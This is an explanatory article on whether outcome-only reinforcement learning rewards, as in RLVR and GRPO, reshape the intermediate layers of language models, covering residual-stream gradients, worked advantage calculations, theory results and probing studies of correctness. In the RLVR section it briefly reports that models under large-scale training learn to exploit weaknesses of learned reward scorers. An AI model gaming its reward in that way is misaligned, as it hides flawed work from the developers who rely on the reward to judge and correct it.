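# Do rewards on final answers shape the intermediate representations of language models?

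## Rewards on final answers and the layers of a language model

Large language models learn to solve problems in mathematics and programming partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a scorer grades them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. When a program can check the solution, developers often score little besides the final answer. A reward based only on the final answer scores neither the reasoning that led to it nor the model's internal computation that produced the reasoning.

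That computation runs through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Researchers have asked how much training on final answers changes the middle layers, and whether those layers hold information about the answer that the training never uses.

### How a hidden state passes through the layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through the layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, then uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to transform each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

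Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each one computes an update and adds it on. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the state after attention has made its addition, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The state at any layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information through it. Information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so what layer 10 wrote may still be there at layer 30, even if no layer in between has used it.

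At the top of the stack a matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, turns the last hidden state $h_L$ into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U h_L)$$

(Both formulas leave out some rescaling steps.) The model draws a token from $p$, appends it to the text and runs again. It applies $W_U$ only to the last hidden state. The middle layers affect the output through what they add to the sum and what later layers compute from it. A training signal that starts at the output has to reach them by the same routes in reverse.

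### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then make it useful through post-training. The post-training recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented family of models, has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses, preference tuning uses comparisons between responses, and the last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* introduced. According to Verma (2026) in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, preference tuning relies on a learned judge, while RLVR relies on a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

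Supervised fine-tuning and RLVR both change the probability of the tokens in a response, and a coefficient sets the amount. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both with one formula. In supervised fine-tuning, the responses come from a dataset that people selected, and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses, and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be negative.

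The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI (2025) described in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company took a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded correct final answers without constraining the content of the reasoning. The reward did not depend only on the answer, since an equally weighted part checked that the model had put its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI chose not to use a process reward model, a separate model that scores individual reasoning steps, because in its experience a model in large-scale training learns to exploit the weaknesses of learned scorers.

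A raw reward of 1 or 0 is a poor guide to how strongly to adjust the model, because a right answer to an easy problem is expected. Algorithms therefore subtract the expected score, called the baseline, from the reward to get the advantage. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need that network. This saves memory and avoids the difficulty of training a network to predict the score accurately at every token when only the last token is scored.

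GRPO samples a group of complete responses, or rollouts, to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts. Take eight rollouts, of which two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives the same number, from the first word of the reasoning to the answer itself. Other splits of the eight give other values:

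| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all eight rollouts agree, as in the last row, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. (GRPO's objective usually also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which does not depend on the reward.) Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of the group's rewards directly scales the update for a prompt, so an evenly split group gets the most weight. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems,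 they estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The variant in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch holds only prompts with mixed results.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models only on their incorrect rollouts, and the results often matched GRPO. Their analysis of the output scores suggests that lowering the probability of a wrong token raises the probabilities of the alternatives in proportion to their existing values. If so, the reward mostly redistributes probability among candidates that were already plausible. This is consistent with small changes inside the network, but the analysis covers only the output scores, so it cannot show what happens in the layers below.

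### Depth and position

"Intermediate" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. One of the problems that Zhu and colleagues use can illustrate the difference. Alice has 3 apples, buys 2 and gives 1 away. How many are left? Suppose a model writes "3 + 2 = 5. 5 − 1 = 4. The answer is 4."

An intermediate step, such as "3 + 2 = 5", is text that the model writes before its final answer. An intermediate layer is a layer partway through the model's depth. The open model Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so the hidden state at layer 18 is halfway up. To produce either the "5" in the step or the "4" in the final answer, the model passes a vector through all of its layers, both intermediate and last.

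An outcome-only reward scores neither the written steps nor the intermediate layers. If the model writes "3 + 2 = 6. 6 − 2 = 4. The answer is 4," two mistakes cancel and the rollout earns full reward, so the false "6" gets the same positive advantage as the correct "4". A process reward model could mark the "6" down. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* tested, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it, so different parts of one rollout can get different advantages. This only makes the signal vary by position. Like any other reward here, the step scores act on the probabilities of output tokens, and they set no target for an intermediate layer such as layer 18. Evidence that outcome-only training neglects intermediate steps therefore doesn't show that it neglects intermediate layers.

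### Reading a hidden state

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from hidden states. Researchers record the hidden states at one layer for many inputs, label each one with the property, fit the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. The model's weights stay fixed. The property could be a word's part of speech or whether the rollout will end in a correct answer. Many probes are linear, meaning they fit a single direction in the hidden state along which the property varies. Researchers keep probes simple because they worry that a more complex one may infer features that the network itself does not use, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

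The logit lens needs no labels. It applies the unembedding $W_U$ to a hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the tokens that score highest, as if that layer were the last. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give an example from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower: at layer 20, the state at the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The method assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last layer, but they may not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that this correction is trained to match the model's final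 output, so it can hide the intermediate computation that a researcher hoped to see.

Neither tool can show that a model uses the information a researcher reads from it. The experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) included a property that was pure noise with respect to the network's task, and probes still recovered it well above chance. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets. A probe could read how deeply nested each position was, yet deleting the corresponding directions from the hidden state did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its partner, reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. These networks had only two layers, and further tests suggested that attention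 does use the nesting information to some degree, even though the networks did not need it to maintain their accuracy on the harder versions.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out what it uses. In one method, activation patching, they copy a hidden state from one run into another and check whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state for "Tower" into a prompt about the Colosseum, and the model's answer changed from Rome to Paris, although the logit lens had ranked "France" above "Paris" in that state.

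A hidden state can also contain the information needed for a correct answer without the model giving that answer. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When it picked wrongly, a linear probe on the last layer still recovered the right value 74% of the time, against about 2% for guessing. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) offers an explanation for such gaps. A probe can use any direction that separates two answers, but the model's output can use only the difference between those answers' rows in the unembedding matrix $W_U$. If the two directions don't align, the probe can recover information that the output doesn't express. In the small model Pythia-1B, replacing an earlier checkpoint's unembedding with a later one markedly improved next-token predictions, even though the hidden states stayed the same.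 Both checkpoints came from ordinary pretraining, without any reward.

### Two questions about outcome-only training

The question about change is whether training with an outcome-only reward alters what the intermediate layers compute. The question about waste is whether such training leaves unused information in those layers that predicts success. These are separate questions, because a layer that training barely changes does not necessarily contain such information.

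But how much training changes the middle layers does not determine how much of their information goes unused. Training could leave the middle layers almost unchanged and adjust only the layers above them to make better use of the information already there. Pythia-1B's swapped unembedding shows that a better readout alone can improve predictions. Training could also change the middle layers substantially and still leave a readable signal there that has no effect on the answer. For example, a signal that an attempt is going wrong does not contain the right answer, so a reward for right answers encourages the model to act on that signal only if doing so produces more of them.

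"Unused" is also ambiguous, because both the model and the training algorithm could use the information in hidden states. A probe that predicts correctness from these states in effect estimates the expected reward, so it could serve as a baseline, but GRPO computes its baseline from the rewards alone. A model might make full use of some information in its answers while its training algorithm ignores that information.

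The two questions need different evidence. Comparing a model before and after training can show that its middle layers changed. To show that information is wasted, researchers have to use it, in the model or in its training, and get better results. A successful probe is not enough, because the information it reads may be redundant or unhelpful.

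## Theory: how a reward on the answer reaches the middle layers

An outcome-only reward can change the middle layers even though it scores only the final answer. Training computes a gradient for each weight, which is how fast the objective would rise if that weight increased slightly, and adjusts the weight accordingly. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, starts at the output and works backward through every operation that contributed to it. The middle layers contribute to every token in a rollout, so they receive gradients too, unless developers freeze them.

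### The gradient on the output scores

Let $z$ be the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities $p$. Suppose the model sampled token $y$ at some position in a rollout with advantage $A$. Leaving aside the drift penalty and a constant for averaging over tokens, GRPO's first update follows the gradient of $A \log p_y$. By the definition of softmax,

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

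A small increase in $z_y$ raises the first term by the same amount. A small increase in any logit $z_k$ raises the sum's logarithm by $p_k$ times that amount. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial (A \log p_y)}{\partial z} = A(e - p)$$

where $e$ has a 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token.

Suppose a model with a two-token vocabulary has $p = (0.7, 0.3)$ and samples the second token. If the rollout is one of two correct ones in a group of eight, then $A = 1.73$. Since $e - p = (-0.7, 0.7)$, the gradient is $(-1.21, 1.21)$, and the update raises the second token's logit and lowers the first token's. If the same token had been sampled in a wrong rollout from that group, $A$ would be −0.58 and the gradient would be $(0.41, -0.41)$. If the correct rollout had contained the first token instead, the gradient would be smaller, $(0.52, -0.52)$, because that token already had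 a probability of 0.7.

Each token in the rollout, including those in intermediate steps, contributes a gradient vector of this kind. The derivation in *ProAS* (2026) shows that these gradients can differ between tokens even though the tokens share one advantage.

### Back through the layers and to earlier tokens

The last hidden state receives the gradient $W_U^\top A(e - p)$. If $w_k$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $k$, this equals

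$$\delta_L = A\Big(w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k\Big)$$

For a positive advantage, the gradient points toward the sampled token's row and away from the average row. Let $F_\ell$ stand for everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream. For a single token, the gradient on the hidden state one layer down is

$$\delta_{\ell-1} = \delta_\ell + \left(\frac{\partial F_\ell}{\partial h_{\ell-1}}\right)^{\!\top} \delta_\ell$$

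The first term is an exact copy of the gradient from above and comes from the residual stream. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backward Lens* that the vector from the top of the network therefore reaches every earlier layer directly and forms part of the gradient of every MLP. The second term accounts for how a small change in layer $\ell$'s input would change what the layer computes.

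These gradients on hidden states determine the gradients on weights. For a weight matrix with input $x$ and output gradient $\delta$, the weight gradient is the outer product of $x$ and $\delta$, summed over tokens. An individual weight gets a large gradient when its input is large and its output strongly affects the training objective.

*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on the gradient at each layer. For one token with probability $p_y$, the gradient's length lies between two multiples of $1 - p_y$. The lower bound depends on every later layer passing back at least a fixed fraction of the gradient. If they do, a token with nonzero advantage always sends some gradient to layer 18, but a token that the model was almost certain to write sends very little. The bounds apply to the whole gradient vector, so the gradient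 can still be zero in individual directions. They also apply to one token at a time, while an actual update averages over hundreds of thousands of tokens whose gradients may cancel.

Attention gives the gradient a second route, from later positions to earlier ones. When the model writes its answer, it reads the hidden states of the reasoning tokens, so the answer's gradient flows back into the layers that computed those states. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested what this route contributes by training models without it. On an artificial task, small transformers sometimes had to output a sum of sines of the ten previous inputs. Their error was below 0.1 with the full gradient and about 1 or more without the gradient from later positions. A model that always output zero would have had an error of 1.26. On ordinary text, removing the route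 made much less difference at the scale of GPT-2, though it mattered more for larger models. These experiments used next-token prediction, but the route is the same when a reward supplies the gradient.

Gradients don't pass through token sampling. During an update, the training algorithm treats the sampled text and its advantage as fixed. If the model writes "3 + 2 = 5" and later reads that text to produce its answer, backpropagation can adjust the hidden states that the later tokens attended to. But it can't calculate how the answer would have changed if the model had written "6" instead. The algorithm can estimate that effect only by comparing rollouts.

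The comparison sometimes gives different credit to different steps. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), when several rollouts in a group begin with the same tokens, GRPO in effect scores that shared opening by the average reward of the rollouts that contain it. Suppose three of the eight rollouts share an opening, and the only two correct rollouts are among them. The average advantage on that opening is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) / 3 = 0.96. If the other five share a different opening, the average advantage on it is −0.58. GRPO makes no equivalent comparison between layers. At each position, all layers get gradients that derive from the same logit gradients, and no layer has a separate target.

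### A signal that the output does not use

Can this process leave useful information unused? Return to the two-token example and let the last hidden state have three coordinates, $h = (0.85, 0, s)$, with the unembedding

$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The logits are $(0.85, 0)$, which gives the probabilities $(0.7, 0.3)$ as before. The third coordinate $s$ holds a signal that predicts correctness, but $W_U$ multiplies it by zero. For the correct rollout, the gradient on the hidden state is

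$$W_U^\top \begin{pmatrix} -1.21 \\ 1.21 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.21 \\ 1.21 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zero means that the reward gives the earlier layers no reason to strengthen, preserve or remove the signal.

The gradient on the weights is different. As *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives for GRPO, the gradient on the unembedding is the logit gradient times the hidden state. With $s = 1$ it is

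$$\begin{pmatrix} -1.21 \\ 1.21 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.03 & 0 & -1.21 \\ 1.03 & 0 & 1.21 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights in the third column, which could read the signal, are zero, but their gradient is nonzero and proportional to $s$. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, they become −0.12 and 0.12, and the output begins to depend on $s$. If the next logit gradient were the same, the third coordinate would receive a gradient of about 0.29, so the layers that compute the signal would also start to adapt. The same reasoning applies to a signal in a middle layer, where the weights that could read it are in the layers above.

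One update proves little, because the next rollout may push the reading weights in the opposite direction. What matters is the average. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances that a rollout ends correctly after the first or the second token. If we average over the model's sampling and leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the gradient on the second logit is

$$p_1 p_2 (q_2 - q_1)$$

The baseline cancels out. The average gradient on the weight from $s$ to the second logit is this quantity times $s$, averaged over prompts. Repeated updates therefore make the second logit depend on the signal $s$ if $s$ varies with which token is better.

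Suppose that a signal $s$ is 1 when the second token is better and $-1$ when the first is, and that each case makes up half of the prompts. Suppose also that the better token leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the worse one 10%. Because $s$ and $q_2 - q_1$ change sign together, the average gradient is 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168 on both kinds of prompt, so the updates add up.

Now suppose that $s$ indicates difficulty instead. When $s = 1$, either token leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, and when $s = -1$, either does so 10% of the time. Then $q_2 - q_1$ is always zero, and so is the average gradient. Yet a probe for correctness would be much more accurate with this signal than with the one that training teaches the model to use. The difficulty signal alone correctly predicts the outcome of a rollout 90% of the time. The other signal does so only 66% of the time, because it identifies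 the better token but not which token the model will choose.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a related example for agents that have separate networks for choosing actions and predicting reward, in which a representation predicts future reward perfectly but lacks the information needed to choose the best action. In a language model, however, a difficulty signal can become relevant to the next token if the model has an option whose value depends on difficulty, such as checking its work. If checking helps on hard problems and wastes tokens on easy ones, the difference in success between "check" and "answer now" varies with difficulty, so training can reinforce use of the signal.

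The model may not learn to use a signal that identifies the better token. If it already chooses well using its other coordinates, $p_1 p_2$ is close to zero, so the gradient is small. A group of rollouts that all receive the same reward produces no gradient. Training may also end before small, noisy updates add up, although common optimizers such as Adam partly compensate by rescaling each weight's step.

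Depth creates another obstacle. Suppose the signal $s$ must pass through two weights, $u$ in one layer and $v$ in a later one, and contributes $vus$ to a logit. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight. If only one is zero, training can raise it, but if both are zero, neither moves, however useful the signal would be. Exact zeros are unusual in a trained network, but learning would also start slowly if both weights were very small.

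### When a correct step earns more reward

The toy case covers a single choice between two tokens. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) extends the same comparison to a chain of intermediate steps. At each step, the model selects one of a fixed set of operations, which the paper calls tasks, and that operation determines the next token. A program checks only the final result. The paper's theorem assumes that training uses only correct rollouts and has no drift penalty.

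Their central quantity is the task-advantage ratio. For operation $j$ at step $s$ (here a position in the chain), it is

$$\rho_{s,j} = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid j \text{ chosen at step } s)}{P(\text{correct} \mid j \text{ not chosen at step } s)}$$

Barzilai and colleagues proved that the expected change in the operation's logit is proportional to

$$P(j \text{ chosen} \mid \text{correct})\,\big(1 - P(j \text{ chosen})\big)\left(1 - \frac{1}{\rho_{s,j}}\right)$$

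The change is positive when the ratio is above 1 and negative when it is below 1. If the right operation has a ratio of at least $1 + \alpha$ at every step, and every wrong one has a ratio below 1, training finds the right chain. The number of updates in the guarantee grows roughly as the square of the chain's length.

The size of $\alpha$ depends on the problem. In a parity problem, the model has to multiply an unknown subset of $d$ inputs, each 1 or −1. A chain with one wrong choice does no better than a coin flip, so a correct choice helps only if all the others are correct too. If the model starts with random choices, $\alpha$ is $1/2^{d-1}$, or about 1 in 524,000 for 20 inputs. In problems where the model can recover from a wrong step, $\alpha$ doesn't necessarily shrink as the chain grows. If the model has a 50% chance of recovering from each error, $\alpha$ is at least 1.

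Whether training reinforces the right operation also depends on the starting model. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing "1, 1" is always correct, writing "2, 2" is correct only when the prompt is 1, and mixed answers are always wrong. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability 0.25 at each step. It then succeeds with probability 0.25 if its first digit is 1, and with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 if its first digit is 2. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.67, so training suppresses writing 1, which is the right operation, and accuracy converges to 50%. If the model instead starts with a probability above one third of writing 1, accuracy converges to 100%. At 0.4, for example, the two success probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3.

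These results are about intermediate steps. They assume that training changes only how often the model selects each operation, not the operations themselves. Barzilai and colleagues justify this assumption with an approximation in which fine-tuning with a small learning rate recombines fixed features from pretraining. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives some empirical support for that approximation, but the theorem isn't further evidence that RLVR leaves the features fixed, because its proof assumes they are.

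### How easy problems open the way to long ones

A model that rarely completes a long chain seldom receives a useful reward. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that feedback on outcomes alone can support efficient learning under certain conditions, but that in some decision processes it is exponentially worse than a reward for each step. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies how mixing easy and hard problems can overcome the difficulty of learning from outcomes alone in a small transformer.

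The model has one attention layer followed by an MLP, and it has to apply a list of $L$ operations to a starting state, one after another. The MLP can already apply any single operation and stays frozen. Reinforcement learning trains only the attention weights, which have to find the right operation in the prompt at each step. The reward depends only on the final state.

Even so, each step gets its own learning signal. It is proportional to the chance that the model chose the right operation there, given that the final state was correct, minus the overall chance that it chose the right operation. This difference is positive under the same condition that puts the task-advantage ratio above 1. Roughly, if $\Delta$ is how much more probability the model gives the right next state than an unrelated one, the gradient for problems of length $L$ is proportional to

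$$\Delta^L (1 - \Delta)$$

For $\Delta = 0.5$, this factor is about 0.016 with 5 steps and about $1.4 \times 10^{-14}$ with 45 steps, so at that stage the model learns practically nothing from the long problems. For $\Delta = 0.98$, the values are 0.018 and 0.008. By then, training on the short problems has improved the attention weights that the long problems also require, and the long problems have begun to contribute to the gradient.

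Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, since nobody schedules the problems from easy to hard. They prove that if each difficulty level is a moderate multiple of the previous one, the model progresses smoothly from one level to the next. If the gaps are large, performance on the harder level stays near zero for a long time and then rises abruptly. Supervised training on every intermediate state doesn't have the same initial barrier.

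Their experiments followed this pattern. The small transformer reached nearly perfect reward and focused attention when trained on chains of 5 operations, but both plateaued when it was trained only on longer chains. They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to multiply numbers. Accuracy passed 90% within 100 updates when the model trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but was still zero after 1,000 updates when it trained only on five-digit numbers. When the training mixture included every length from three to nine digits, the longer problems became learnable one after another.

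Easy examples play a similar role in a theorem that Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026). Their one-layer transformer has to follow a chain of links to its end. It learns to write out the chain link by link if training includes enough short examples. Otherwise, its behavior stays nearly unchanged for an exponentially long time. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on arithmetic problems. Training only on the hardest difficulty level gave 52.9% accuracy at that level, while training on an even mixture of all levels gave 96.2%.

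Unlike the task-advantage theorem, these two results involve a component of the network. They prove that a reward on the final answer can reorganize the attention weights inside a transformer, but they still address how the model learns a sequence of written steps. Both proofs assume that only the attention in a single layer is trained, while the weights that turn what it retrieves into an output stay fixed. Ran-Milo and colleagues found similar behavior in experiments that trained both sets of weights in their small model, but they describe deeper networks as theoretically unexplored.

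### The output classifier and the features below it

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, comes closest to a theory of representations. The paper asks how an update on one piece of text changes the model's predictions on another. Let $\phi$ and $\phi'$ be the last hidden states for the two texts, which the paper calls features, and let $J$ and $J'$ be their derivatives with respect to all the weights below the unembedding. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the logits for the second text change by approximately

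$$\eta A \Big[ (\phi' \cdot \phi)\, I + W_U J' J^\top W_U^\top \Big] (e - p)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. (In the paper, the reward, less a drift penalty, takes the place of $A$.) Tomihari calls the first term in the brackets the representation component. The name is a little misleading, because this term comes from changing the unembedding, or output classifier, while the features stay as they are. The other term, the gradient component, comes from changing the weights that produce the features.

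The representation component depends on how similar the two hidden states are. Across prompts, the average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 would mean all the states point the same way. Tomihari proved that if the inner products between hidden states are never negative, rewarding a token in one text makes this component favor the same token in every other text. That could help explain why reinforcement learning makes models more confident and their outputs less diverse.

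A large coordinate shared by every prompt also complicates the toy case. Two prompts with hidden states $(0.85, 0, 1)$ and $(0.85, 0, -1)$ have an inner product of −0.28, so updating the classifier on one prompt pushes its output on the other in the opposite direction, as the signal requires. If we add a fourth coordinate that equals 3 on every prompt, the inner product becomes 8.72. The first state's inner product with itself is 10.72, so the update now pushes the outputs on both prompts almost equally. Training can still learn to tell the prompts apart, but only from the difference between large updates that mostly cancel, whereas a probe can ignore the shared coordinate.

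Because the classifier also appears in the gradient component, Tomihari suggested training it first. The experiment trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO on general instructions, updating only the classifier for one pass through the data and then all the weights. The classifier-only stage improved the reward very little, but the next stage improved it faster than training all the weights from the start did, especially in its first pass.

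The features changed about as much as they did under ordinary GRPO, so the head start did not come from protecting them. The classifier's weights also did not grow overall, and their largest changes were for tokens related to document structure, such as the end-of-text marker and section headings. The head start suggests that adjusting the readout can help later training even when it accomplishes little alone, but one pass at a very low learning rate is a weak test of what a classifier could achieve. The scores also came from a learned reward model, so the experiment doesn't directly test RLVR.

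### Which layers would change

It is hard to predict where training will change a deep network, even when the gradient at the output is known. In the earlier example, a signal reaches a logit through two weights, $u$ in a middle layer and $v$ in a later one. If $u = 0.1$ and $v = 1$, the gradient on $u$ is ten times as large as the gradient on $v$. Swapping the values swaps the gradients. A change to either weight could have the same effect on the answer, and the pretrained weights influence which change training makes.

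None of the three accounts resolves this for a large model. The task-advantage theorem doesn't model layers. The implicit curriculum result has only one trainable layer, so it can't show how training divides changes among layers. The learning-dynamics formula covers deep networks, but it combines everything below the classifier into one term and measures features only at the last hidden state, so it can't distinguish a change at layer 10 from one at layer 30.

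The accounts don't prove that outcome-only training wastes information either. Apart from GRPO's normalization and the drift penalty, the average gradient on a weight is the slope of the expected reward with respect to that weight. If this slope is zero for the weights through which the model could use a signal, using the signal slightly more would not, to first order, raise the expected reward. A proof of waste would have to show that a larger or coordinated change would raise it and that training fails to find that change.

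## Probing studies: what hidden states reveal about correctness

The theory doesn't determine how much information about success a trained model's hidden states contain. Researchers estimate this by training probes on these states to predict whether the model's answers are correct. Most report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

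Several studies probed hidden states partway through the written reasoning but took them from the last layer, so their results are evidence about intermediate reasoning steps, not intermediate layers.

### Before the first token

A model's hidden states can be used to predict whether its answer will be right before it has written any of it. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that checks code with unit tests. The model passed 40.1% of them on its first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted which attempts would pass, with a mean AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks.

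Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, so the probe might have been relying on length. To check, Di Cicco estimated how each of the hidden state's 2,560 coordinates varied linearly with prompt length, subtracted that part and trained the probe again. The AUROC fell only to 0.842. Length is therefore not the main explanation, but the subtraction doesn't remove other clues to difficulty, such as the topic of the task. The model also had to finish within 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which tasks need long programs. The study recorded only layers 29 to 36 of the model's 36, where the scores barely differed, so it gives no evidence about the middle layers.

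Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, examined the whole depth of six chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models answered trivia questions from TriviaQA, which GPT-4o marked, and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which a text-matching program marked. The predictor was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and it worked from the first token of each answer. In one version it received the raw hidden state from the best layer. In another it received summaries of the logit lens at every layer, such as how spread out the token probabilities were and how highly the chosen token ranked. The AUROC varied between models:

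| Input to the predictor | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.62–0.77 | 0.58–0.74 |
| Logit-lens summaries, all layers | 0.75–0.85 | 0.71–0.94 |
| The model's stated confidence in its answer | 0.51–0.78 | 0.50–0.63 |

The models' token probabilities were a better guide to correctness than their stated confidence, which was usually a poor one. On TriviaQA, the predictor's most important features for every model came from the last layer's probabilities. These are part of the output, so some of the information the predictor used was available without looking at hidden states.

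In all six models, predictors that used only the layers below the last beat predictors that used only the last layer. Liu and colleagues take this to suggest that intermediate layers can carry more information about correctness than the last one. This is some of the most direct evidence about depth, but part of the advantage may come from averaging noisy readings across dozens of layers instead of using just one. The paper also emphasizes an accuracy of about 75%, which should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting "correct". For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, that baseline would be right 73.5% of the time, and the hidden-state predictor was right 78.5% of the time.

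A probe can also learn the quirks of one dataset. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained linear probes on the question alone and tested them on other datasets. The direction learned from TriviaQA transferred best overall, but not to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Some of the other directions seemed to capture dataset-specific cues that happened to correlate with correctness. The weak transfer to mathematics matters here because RLVR relies heavily on math problems.

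### During the reasoning

Reasoning models often write down a candidate answer and then keep working. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether hidden states can be used to predict which of these intermediate answers are correct. They studied QwQ-32B and five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, the latter trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They split the reasoning into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and merged the chunks until each contained an intermediate answer. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted those answers and checked them against the correct ones. The probe, a small network that was in many cases linear, predicted whether each chunk's answer was correct from the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's final token.

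For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on the harder MATH dataset and 0.67 on the logic puzzles of KnowLogic. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version, it exceeded 0.9 on AIME competition problems. The predicted probabilities were usually close to the observed success rates, with an average gap of 0.1 or less in most cases and 0.14 in the worst. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on MATH (0.80) but fell to 0.56 on KnowLogic.

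The signal appears before the intermediate answer does. On MATH, the probe's accuracy for the same Llama model peaked at 79% near the end of a chunk. It was 14% lower one tenth of the way through and 10% lower halfway through. Most of the improvement came in the first tenth of the chunk and just before the answer.

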